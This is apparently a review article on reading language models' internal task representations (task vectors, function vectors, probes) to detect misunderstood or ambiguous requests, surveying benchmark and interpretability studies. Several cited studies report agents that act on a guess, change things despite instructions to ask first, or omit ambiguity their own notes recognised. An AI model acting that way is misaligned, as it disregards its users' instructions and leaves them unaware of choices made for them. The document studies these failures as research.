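# Reading internal task representations to catch misunderstood requests

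## Intended, inferred and performed tasks

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to written requests. People rarely write down everything they want, so a model has to infer the task as well as perform it, and it can infer the wrong one. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside these models, has found internal signals that represent the inferred task. If people could read those signals reliably, they might catch a misunderstanding before anyone acts on the answer, or notice that the model has not settled on one of two interpretations of the request.

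*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" as an example because Meta's 2023 accounts support two correct answers: 46.75 billion dollars for the whole company and 62.87 billion for the Family of Apps segment. A user who wants the company total but gets the segment figure has received a correct answer to a different question.

The intended task is what the user wants done, here reporting the company total. The inferred task is the one represented in the model's internal state. The performed task is what the output does. The inferred and performed tasks usually match, but a model could represent the task as finding the company total and still copy a number from the wrong row of the table. The performed task can also match the intended one by luck. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites using a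 user's first-person view, reviewers examined 78 runs in which the agent had selected the right item. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. A grader looking only at results would have credited the agents with understanding the request in all 78 runs.

### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the user gets a wrong figure. There are at least four explanations.

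Four different failures can produce the same wrong number, stated with confidence. The model may have taken the question to be about the segment, so that the inferred task differs from the intended one, which is misidentification. It may have given weight to both readings without settling on either, and output a number because it had to give some answer, which is task uncertainty. It may have inferred the intended task correctly but lacked a necessary fact, and filled it in with a guess it didn't flag. Or it may have had the right task and all the facts, but performed the task incorrectly.

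The usual way to separate misunderstanding from lack of skill, without looking inside the model, is to supply the missing information and see whether performance recovers. In FinInteract, five models answered between 90% and 95% of questions correctly when told which interpretation the user meant, but the best of them managed only 28.9% when left to clarify for themselves. Lack of skill at reading financial accounts therefore explains little of the failure. Wang and colleagues excluded any question on which a model hit the intended interpretation in two or more of ten blind attempts, so guessing was bound to do badly, and the low score mostly measures how poorly the agents used their chance to ask.

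Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, ran a similar comparison on software and research tasks. Each task came with either a full specification or a partial instruction from a user who did not know all the requirements. The project's files and behaviour contained evidence for every requirement. In their running example, the user asks for a module that retries timed-out payments. According to the logs, most of those payments had gone through, so a literal retry would charge customers twice. The success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the partial instruction instead of the full specification. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B completed none of the tasks under either condition, so reading its inferred task would not have helped.

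This method, though, cannot tell misidentification from task uncertainty, because a clarifying answer resolves both. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Ambig-DS*. They took data-science tasks with one column to predict, renamed that column, and added a decoy built to look equally plausible. Writing $\theta^*$ for the intended framing and $\hat\theta$ for the one the agent commits to, they counted a misframing whenever an agent submitted valid work with $\hat\theta \neq \theta^*$ without asking for clarification. Five agents did so on 39% to 63% of tasks. They counted crashes, rejected submissions and timeouts separately, so lack of skill of that kind does not inflate the misframing count.

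The error rate is unsurprising. With two nearly indistinguishable columns, a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and an agent that always chose the column named "val_1" would have been wrong on 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39%. The more damning finding is that at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user override it, even where the agent's working notes acknowledged the ambiguity. A 50% error rate could come from a model that is uncertain on every task or from one that is always confident but picks the wrong column half the time. A single submission can't distinguish these cases, but the model's internal state might.

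### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

Missing information and multiple readings often travel under one name. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, separate them by splitting problem-solving into two stages. First the model turns the words into a problem, with known quantities, unknown quantities and something to find. Then it solves the problem. An ambiguous request goes wrong at the first stage, since the words yield several problems, each of which has an answer. An underspecified request goes wrong at the second. Their example is Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many has she now? Everyone agrees on the equation,

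$$y = x_0 - 1,$$

and nobody can solve it without the starting number $x_0$.

The difference affects what we might find inside a model. An ambiguous request has several candidate tasks, so there may be several candidate representations to look for. In the example of Janet's eggs, there is only one task and the model infers it correctly, so a reading of the inferred task would show no error even while the model invented a number of eggs.

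Underspecification is probably also harder than ambiguity for a model to notice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas nothing in the text indicates a missing fact. When they asked models directly how many facts a logic puzzle lacked, the models called an incomplete puzzle complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

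The line between an ambiguous request and one with a missing input is not sharp in practice. If a user asks for a company's income without giving the year, FinInteract counts the question as ambiguous, but someone else could fairly call the year a missing input. A workable test for ambiguity is whether one can write down the candidate tasks and solve each one.

### How often agents ask in 2026

Agents still commonly act on a guess. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which eleven models handled office chores such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fitted the description. The system instructions told the models to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they changed something before asking in 38.8% of ambiguous runs, with models ranging from 20.0% to 62.2%. The rate was 76.1% when the matching items belonged to an email thread or a recurring series of meetings,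 and 10.6% when they stood alone.

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, ask even less often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected real queries that researchers had later reworded, to see what people tend to leave out. They then removed the same kinds of detail (scope, technical terms, preferences) from benchmark questions and gave the stripped questions to three agents. The agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 47% to 97% of runs, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the detail removed. The highest rate of asking the user was 18%, for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark's most heavily stripped questions. The two agents built specifically for deep research asked in at most 5% of runs under any condition. Agents that noticed something missing but didn't ask usually stated an assumption and carried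 on.

Stating the assumption did not clearly help. In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated its assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the worst gaps and miss the mild ones, which would produce this pattern even if stating assumptions were harmless.

In one of the study's cases, the agent misunderstood a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery because the question had lost its mention of the surgery. The agent's report drifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question's criteria fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, citation accuracy did not fall significantly, so a reader checking the sources would have found little wrong.

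*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic estimate of how much clarification would help. It contains 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version inside four harnesses (a harness is the software that feeds a model its context and executes its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. The benchmark measures completion, meaning that the work got done, and success, meaning that it got done without breaking the task's rules, including any left out of the request.

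| Version of the request | Completion (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with clarification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

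Nobody actually answered the agents' questions. The last column replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The estimated gain is

$$g = E[\,C\,(F - J)\,],$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, $J$ is the run's actual success and $F$ is the matching average with complete information. For unclear goals the gain comes to 15.4 points of completion and 15.3 points of success. Missing goals supply most of it, with about 24 points against 7 for ambiguous ones. The estimate assumes that a reply restores everything the request left out and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start, which is generous.

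Even so, 15 points is only about a quarter of the drop in success. Success averaged under 19% with unclear goals, against 76.5% with complete requests. By the same formula, the remaining 42 points or so come from runs in which the agent never asked. A method that could detect that the agent had the goal wrong or was unsure of it, without waiting for it to ask, could recover up to roughly that much. The constraint rows are less promising, because an agent can have the goal exactly right and still break a rule that is missing from the request.

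### What happens inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so that at layer $\ell$

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from a small network that works on one token at a time. An attention head moves information between positions by bringing a weighted mix of information from the tokens so far to the current one. The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream, and the vector a model computes at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model has computed about the task must therefore reach that final position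 to affect the next token, which is why researchers often look there.

Much of the evidence about tasks comes from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from the prompt with no change to its weights. Given the demonstrations "hot: cold, tall: short" followed by "big:", a model will continue with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This suits experiments because the researcher knows the intended task and can change it by changing the demonstrations.

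A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The simplest computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. It learns the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from labelled examples, such as requests marked ambiguous or clear. A probe that works shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can apply activation patching, in which they save an activation from one run, substitute it for the corresponding activation in another run, and measure how the output changes.

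Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positives are, so it can make a detector of rare errors look better than it is. If a model misreads 50 of 1,000 requests, a detector that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950 is respectable, but 95 of its 135 alarms are false.

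### The argument in six premises

An internal reading is any estimate of the inferred task, or of task uncertainty, from activations. The claim that such readings can reveal misunderstood requests depends on six premises, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. The model forms a compact representation of the task it has inferred. Compact means something like a single vector or the output of a few attention heads; task vectors and function vectors are the main candidates. If the information lay smeared across the whole network, there would be little to read in practice.

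2. The representation stays the same however the user puts the task. Researchers tend to build their readers on tidy lists of demonstrations, while users write sentences. A reader tied to one format would report a change of task whenever the wording changed.

3. The signal that researchers read is the one that drives the output. A model could carry a perfectly legible trace of one task and perform another.

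4. Uncertainty leaves a trace. A model torn between two readings ought to look different inside from a model that has settled. It might not. If models commit to the first plausible reading and give the other no weight, an ambiguous request will look just like a clear one.

5. An observer can recognise an error by comparing the inferred task with something else. Reporting the income of Family of Apps is a perfectly good task, and it becomes an error only because this user wanted the company total. The user's intention is not in the activations, except so far as the prompt conveys it. An alarm for wavering could do without an outside standard. For a confident misreading some standard seems unavoidable, such as the user's confirmation or a later message in the conversation.

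6. The reading adds to what outside methods already give. One can ask the model to restate the task, or sample ten answers and see whether they agree, and neither requires access to activations. The best reason to expect something extra is that models sometimes recognise an ambiguity and answer without mentioning it.

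## How a task can be extracted as a vector

In October 2023 two research groups, working separately, found that they could take a task out of one prompt and put it into another. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) did this by copying a single activation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) did it by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. The models in both papers are several generations old, but later tests of premise 1, that a model forms a compact representation of the task it has inferred, still build on these methods.

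The term "task vector" has two meanings, both still in use. Gabriel Ilharco and others coined it for a direction in a model's weight space, found by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after. Hendel and colleagues reused it for an activation, which exists only while the model processes a particular prompt. Only the activation can show how a model has interpreted a particular request.

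### Copying a single activation

The prompts in Hendel and colleagues' experiments look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should answer "Yellow". Their hypothesis was that the model does this in two steps: early layers work out a rule from the demonstrations, and later layers apply the rule to the query. With $T$ for the model, $S$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query,

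$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the step that finds the rule, $f$ is the step that applies it, and $\theta$ is the task vector. Nothing in the architecture forces a model to work this way. Every layer can draw on both the demonstrations and the query, so the model could compare "Corn" with each earlier item and never form a rule at all.

To test the hypothesis, they had to keep the two steps apart:

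1. Write the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →". The dummy keeps the real query out of the task vector. (Blocking the model's attention to the query instead worked poorly.)
2. Run the model and save the activation at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Start a new run that contains only the real query and an arrow, "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's activation with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

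The second run contains no demonstrations, so if the model answers "Yellow" more often with the copied activation than without it, the activation must have supplied the task.

They chose $L$ by testing different layers on a development set and keeping the most accurate one. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all seven models, which ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. This roughly fits the two-step account, because at early layers the arrow's representation does not yet encode the task from the demonstrations, and after late layers too few remain to carry it out.

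The 18 tasks covered letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, and each had a one-token answer. Models given a copied vector kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

Results vary a good deal around those averages. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the vector for turning capitals into lower case reached 46% accuracy, compared with 100% for demonstrations. On the smallest Pythia model, accuracy at translating English to Spanish was 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations. But for giving the next letter of the alphabet, GPT-J's accuracy was 100% with the vector and only 86% with demonstrations. How much of a task fits into one activation seems to depend on the task, even among tasks this simple.

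Another of their results matters more for reading a task, as opposed to transplanting it. They extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks and formed distinct clusters. If someone has already mapped these clusters, an observer could therefore identify the task in a new prompt by checking which cluster its vector falls into.

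### When the vector and the prompt disagree

In an ordinary run the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the model might have a task vector but not use it. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of task A and overwriting the activation at the arrow with a vector for task B.

| Task in the demonstrations (A) | Task of the injected vector (B) | Accuracy on A without injection | Accuracy on B with injection |
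|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

This is a deliberately induced misidentification. The prompt shows one task, but the internal state represents another, and the output follows the internal state. Someone reading the vector could therefore usually predict the answer before the model produced a word, but would usually be wrong if they relied on the prompt. If natural misunderstandings work the same way, they should be visible in the same place.

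It is unclear whether they do when a model misreads a vague request. The injected vectors came from clean demonstrations of task B. A misread request has no such demonstrations, so its vector may be weaker or more mixed. The experiment also covered only three pairs of tasks, and the list pair is poor evidence. Without demonstrations, the LLaMA models returned the first item of a list between 77% and 96% of the time, so removing task A might be enough to produce the first item, whatever the injected vector contained. The other two pairs don't have this problem, because the same models almost never produced upper case or "-ing" forms without demonstrations.

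### Adding up a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder version of this idea. They averaged GPT-J's activation at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no demonstrations. The model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. A whole activation also contains information other than the task, such as traces of the format and the last few words, so they looked for the components that carry the task.

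Their search used prompts with shuffled answers. In a list of antonyms, for example, "hot" might be paired with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The prompt keeps its words and layout but no longer demonstrates a task. They then restored one attention head at a time to its normal output to see which heads brought the right answer back.

First they computed each head's normal output for a task $t$ by averaging over a set $P_t$ of 100 intact prompts with ten demonstrations each:

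$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p),$$

where $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. Next they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, substituted the average for that one head's output, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y].$$

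Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the correct antonym has a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.20 after the substitution, the head's effect is 0.15. They averaged the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and ranked all the heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-ranked heads, a set they call $\mathcal{A}$:

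$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Most of GPT-J's ten are in its early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

Todd and colleagues used the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This keeps whatever else the activation held, which was lost when Hendel and colleagues overwrote the activation.

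| Model | No demonstrations (%) | With function vector (%) | Shuffled demonstrations (%) | With function vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These scores are averages over six tasks. On GPT-J without demonstrations, adding an average of the whole activation reached only 9.5%, so most of the improvement came from selecting the heads. The scores count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten correct demonstrations. A score of 57.5% therefore means that, with the vector, GPT-J answered a bit more than half of those queries, although including the other queries changed the results little. Accuracy was higher with shuffled demonstrations, probably because even scrambled answers show what kind of answer is wanted.

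The vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% and Llama 2 70B to 74.2% on 34 further tasks. They had little effect on GPT-J for some tasks, including synonyms and film review sentiment.

### Antonyms in both methods

Finding antonyms is a useful example because both groups tested it and later researchers kept returning to it. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 7B gave the correct antonym 33% of the time when prompted with only "word →". Copying in the task vector raised this to 74%, slightly above the 70% the model reached with demonstrations. LLaMA 13B scored 19% with the bare prompt, 74% with the task vector and 80% with demonstrations.

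GPT-J is the only model that both groups used. Hendel and colleagues' task vector raised its accuracy on antonyms from 43% to 68%, while Todd and colleagues' function vector raised it to 48.2%. The higher score doesn't show that the task vector is the better method, because the word lists and prompt formats differ. In Hendel and colleagues' format, a bare arrow was evidently enough for GPT-J to produce many of the antonyms without the vector. In Todd and colleagues' format, it averaged only 5.5% across the six tasks without the vector.

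Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary English sentences. One of these served as another conflict experiment because it called for a synonym. It began "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a word in place of x. GPT-J completed it with an antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector and 2.4% of the time without it.

Antonyms also help show that the vector must trigger further computation in later layers, rather than act as a fixed offset between words. If adding $v$ to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then $2v = 0$ and the two words would have identical representations. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers.

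A function vector is legible to some extent. When Todd and colleagues projected the antonym vector onto GPT-J's vocabulary, the top words included "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". They then built a second vector to match the first one's top 100 words, but it produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the original. The English-to-French vector worked about as well as the original antonym vector even though its top tokens were mostly gibberish, so a function vector can evidently work without containing a readable label.

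### How task vectors form in training

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small models from scratch to study where task vectors come from. In their main task, every prompt uses a hidden list of six numbers $w$, and the answer for each input $x$ is $y = w \cdot x$. To identify the task, the model has to work out $w$ from the examples.

A model with three layers formed a usable task vector. When given a new $x$ and a vector from an earlier prompt, it had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with roughly 1.2 for random predictions. It did a little better when given the examples themselves. The vector appeared only when inputs and answers followed each other directly, not when they were separated by a token such as the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models use the arrow's meaning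 to summarise the task at that token, while the arrow has no meaning for a model trained from scratch.

Task vectors were harder to extract from deeper models. When Yang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model in the usual way, it learned tasks well from examples, but vectors taken from it did hardly better than chance. The task information appeared to be spread over several layers. In some settings, the vector was clearest after about four examples and became less clear as more were added, though the model's answers stayed good.

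This is the most worrying of these results for premise 1. A model can infer a task correctly and perform it well without forming a compact representation that can be read. A blank reading could therefore mean either that the model failed to identify the task or that it identified the task in a way the method doesn't capture. The result comes from toy models solving regression problems, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in large language models.

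Yang and colleagues also remedied this by adding a second term to the training loss. It penalised the model whenever a vector from a chosen layer did not enable it to answer a new query without examples. The vectors then worked nearly as well as the examples did, as long as the chosen layer was not among the earliest. Ordinary performance did not suffer, and in one task the model did better when the rule changed early in the prompt. A developer who wanted tasks to be readable from a model's internals might be able to train for this.

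### Task vectors as blended demonstrations

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed that a task vector is a blend of the demonstrations, and that injecting it is like giving the model a single demonstration. They derived this for a simplified transformer with linear attention, in which the arrow token collects a weighted sum of the demonstrated inputs and outputs.

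The account implies a limit. Put the demonstrated inputs in the columns of a matrix $X$, the outputs in the columns of $Y$, and the blending weights in a vector $\beta$. The injected vector then acts as one demonstration with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$. From one demonstration, the best single-layer model of this kind estimates the task, up to a scaling factor, as

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}.$$

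This matrix has rank one, so every output $W'x$ is a multiple of the same vector $Y\beta$. Suppose a task must work in both directions, so that $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$. Then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $Y\beta$, which gives $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W'$ again gives $x = W'y = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. Of these two-way tasks, a single vector could represent only copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

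Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 7B. With a task vector, the model converted lower case to upper with 91% accuracy and upper to lower with 99%. When the two tasks were mixed, so that the model had to switch each letter to the opposite case, accuracy was 100% with demonstrations but 55% with the vector. The model usually produced the right letter, but in a random case. Accuracy on mixed English–French translation fell from 54% with demonstrations to 35% with the vector. Accuracy on antonyms, which the theory treats as a form of negation, fell less, from 83% to 73%.

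The failures are convincing, but the explanation for them is less so. Taken literally, a rank-one matrix cannot turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, because all its outputs lie along one direction, yet the vector produced the right capital with 91% accuracy. The later layers of a real model must therefore do much that the linear theory leaves out. The exception for antonyms also looks a little convenient, because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in very similar sentences and there is no obvious reason for their representations to be negatives of each other.

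The limit would matter for ordinary requests, though, because many contain a condition. "Reply in whatever language the customer used" is one task with several branches, much like the case-switching task. If one vector cannot hold all the branches, a reading might show only part of what the model has understood. Dong and colleagues injected several vectors into prompts that also contained a few demonstrations, which beat a single vector by only one or two points on two-way tasks.

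In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tested the blending idea on function vectors in real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They extracted a vector for each demonstration by masking attention so that the last token could draw only on that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors, with the same weights for every prompt in a batch, came close to the function vector of the whole prompt. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Injecting the reconstructed vector also produced most of the original's effect.

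The weights depended on how much each demonstration helped to identify the task. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two out of three demonstrations fitted more than one rule. In one set of ten-demonstration prompts, the unambiguous demonstrations received 32% of the attention that the relevant heads gave to demonstrations when the model could not relate the demonstrations to one another, and 61% when it could. Their approach is also better suited to single requests because they used a separate function vector for each prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged across a hundred prompts that they knew to show the same task, which is impossible with a single request from a user.

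Some vectors combine in a more structured way. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in this list" from three simpler ones:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

On GPT-J, the composed vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations and 15% for a function vector extracted directly for the task. The same arithmetic failed when the task was to give the antonym of the last word, where it was right 7% of the time, compared with 25% for demonstrations. So a vector can sometimes represent a task with parts, but the parts may not be separable.

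### Heads that work against the answer

A function vector sums the outputs of attention heads as though they all favored the same answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to the demonstrated task in three small Pythia models and found that many of them push against the correct answer. The prompts asked the models to label pairs of numbers according to a hidden rule. Switching off the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

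In one of the six, switching off the supporting heads lowered the average score for the correct answer by 0.25, and switching off the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Switching off both groups left the score almost unchanged, so measuring only the total effect would have suggested that these heads did nothing. The roles also varied with the task. One group of heads suppressed correct labels in a rule task but supported correct answers in an antonym task.

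Todd and colleagues' ranking favours heads that raise the probability of the right answer, which should exclude those that lower it most. But it averages over tasks, so a head that helps with most of them could still hurt performance on one. Rankings by size alone seem more likely to include heads that hurt performance. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes one such method, mean-field analysis, which selects the heads whose output on task prompts differs most from their average over ordinary text. A large difference could come from a head that helps or one that hurts.

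### A test on 36 models

The original papers each tested a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, it measured what share of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations a vector could recover.

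| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of pairings | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The defaults resemble those of Todd and colleagues. The search for the second row covered every layer, up to 1,024 heads, and strengths from half to 64 times normal. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result from each search, on 50 word pairs per task, so these figures are more likely to overstate performance than understate it. Still, almost a quarter of pairings never reached half of normal accuracy.

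The number of heads needed to build a function vector indicates how compact the task representation is. For Mistral 7B on capital cities, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512, or half. Translation from English into other languages also needed more heads than most tasks. A single vector summed over half the model's heads is not evidence that a few components carry the task.

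On average, the kind of further training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved function vectors, particularly when they included many heads, but made task vectors worse. Results from raw models may therefore not carry over to the models that nearly everyone uses. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors seem to capture similar information, but that function vectors did not work on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have a newer architecture. It suggests this is because activations in those models grow so large in later layers that adding a vector of ordinary size makes little difference.

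If that is right, the task may well be present in Gemma 3 and the injection too weak. The same doubt applies to many of the failures in *Steering off Course*. A successful injection shows that a vector carries the task, but a failed one could mean that the task is spread out, that the experimenter chose the wrong layer or strength, or that the model never formed a task representation. Catching misunderstandings doesn't require a successful injection. An observer only has to tell one task's vector from another's, as Hendel and colleagues could with their clusters in LLaMA 7B, and a vector too weak to steer a model might still be distinctive enough for that.

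## Whether the same task looks the same under different prompts

Hendel and colleagues found their clusters using prompts in a single format, a few word pairs joined by arrows. A map of those clusters helps with a request such as "what's the opposite of generous?" or a pasted multiple-choice question only if the task has a similar internal representation in those prompts, which is premise 2.

### Function vectors from instructions

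Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two usual ways of setting a task. For example, a prompt ending in "Egypt" can start with a few countries and their capitals, or with the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". They extracted a function vector from each kind of prompt for 50 of the simple tasks that Todd and colleagues had used.

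Finding a baseline for the instructions was the hard part. Todd and colleagues had used demonstrations with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced each instruction with text of about the same length and probability under the model. They used random-looking strings of tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles, and instructions for other tasks. For example, "In normal gas exchange" or "Change to past state" might replace "Create an opposing term".

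A larger model wrote the instructions, and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each task. They then followed Todd and colleagues' method, using the top 20 heads.

Adding these vectors to prompts that contained only the query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With the written instructions, the two main instruction-tuned Llama models reached 83% and 85%, so the vectors conveyed much of the task but not all of it.

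The heads were mostly different, though. The top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared 7 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so instructions and demonstrations clearly rely on some of the same heads. But an observer who read only the top 20 demonstration heads would miss at least 13 of the 20 that matter most for instructions. Even the shared heads behaved somewhat differently under the two kinds of prompt. Their outputs under short and long instructions were more similar to each other than to their outputs under demonstrations.

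Instructions also seem to spread the task across more attention heads than demonstrations do. Across the four main Llama models, the top 20 demonstration heads had average effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the top 20 instruction heads. This is awkward for monitoring, because people use instructions more often than demonstrations.

A function vector depends on which heads it is built from and which prompts they are recorded on. Davidson and colleagues found heads with one kind of prompt and recorded them on the other. Vectors from heads found with instructions but recorded on demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than vectors from heads found with demonstrations but recorded on instructions. If one set of heads had to serve for both kinds of prompt, the instruction heads would probably be the better choice. In control tests, vectors built from the heads with the weakest effects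 did nothing, while those built from the heads with the most negative effects often lowered accuracy.

The highest-ranked heads were similar for all three types of replacement text, though instructions for other tasks gave a somewhat different set than random tokens or Wikipedia fragments did. Those two remove any sign of a task, whereas another instruction only changes which task it is. The comparison with another instruction is the relevant one for detecting misidentified tasks, so averaging over all three types, as Davidson and colleagues did, may not select the best heads for that purpose.

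Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once, at the same layer. In three of the four main models this worked better than either vector alone, which suggests that the two contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector. Doubling one vector compared less well with combining the two when they used the best layer for each model, or tested vectors in the setting they did not come from. The two vectors probably contain some complementary information, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

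Davidson and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to find a way to monitor inferred tasks that works for every form of prompt. They expect particular trouble with prompts that mix several forms or deliberately obscure the task. Their evidence comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they point out that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists. They also tested only function vectors, so Hendel and colleagues' task vectors might transfer better between forms of prompt.

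### Reading the end of the instruction

If instructions need their own reader, it matters where in the prompt that reader looks. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, before the model had processed the query. Their main tasks came in pairs with the same queries but different instructions. In one pair, the model had to give either the antonym or the comparative form of an adjective. In another, it had to either give an animal's typical colour or say whether the animal could fly.

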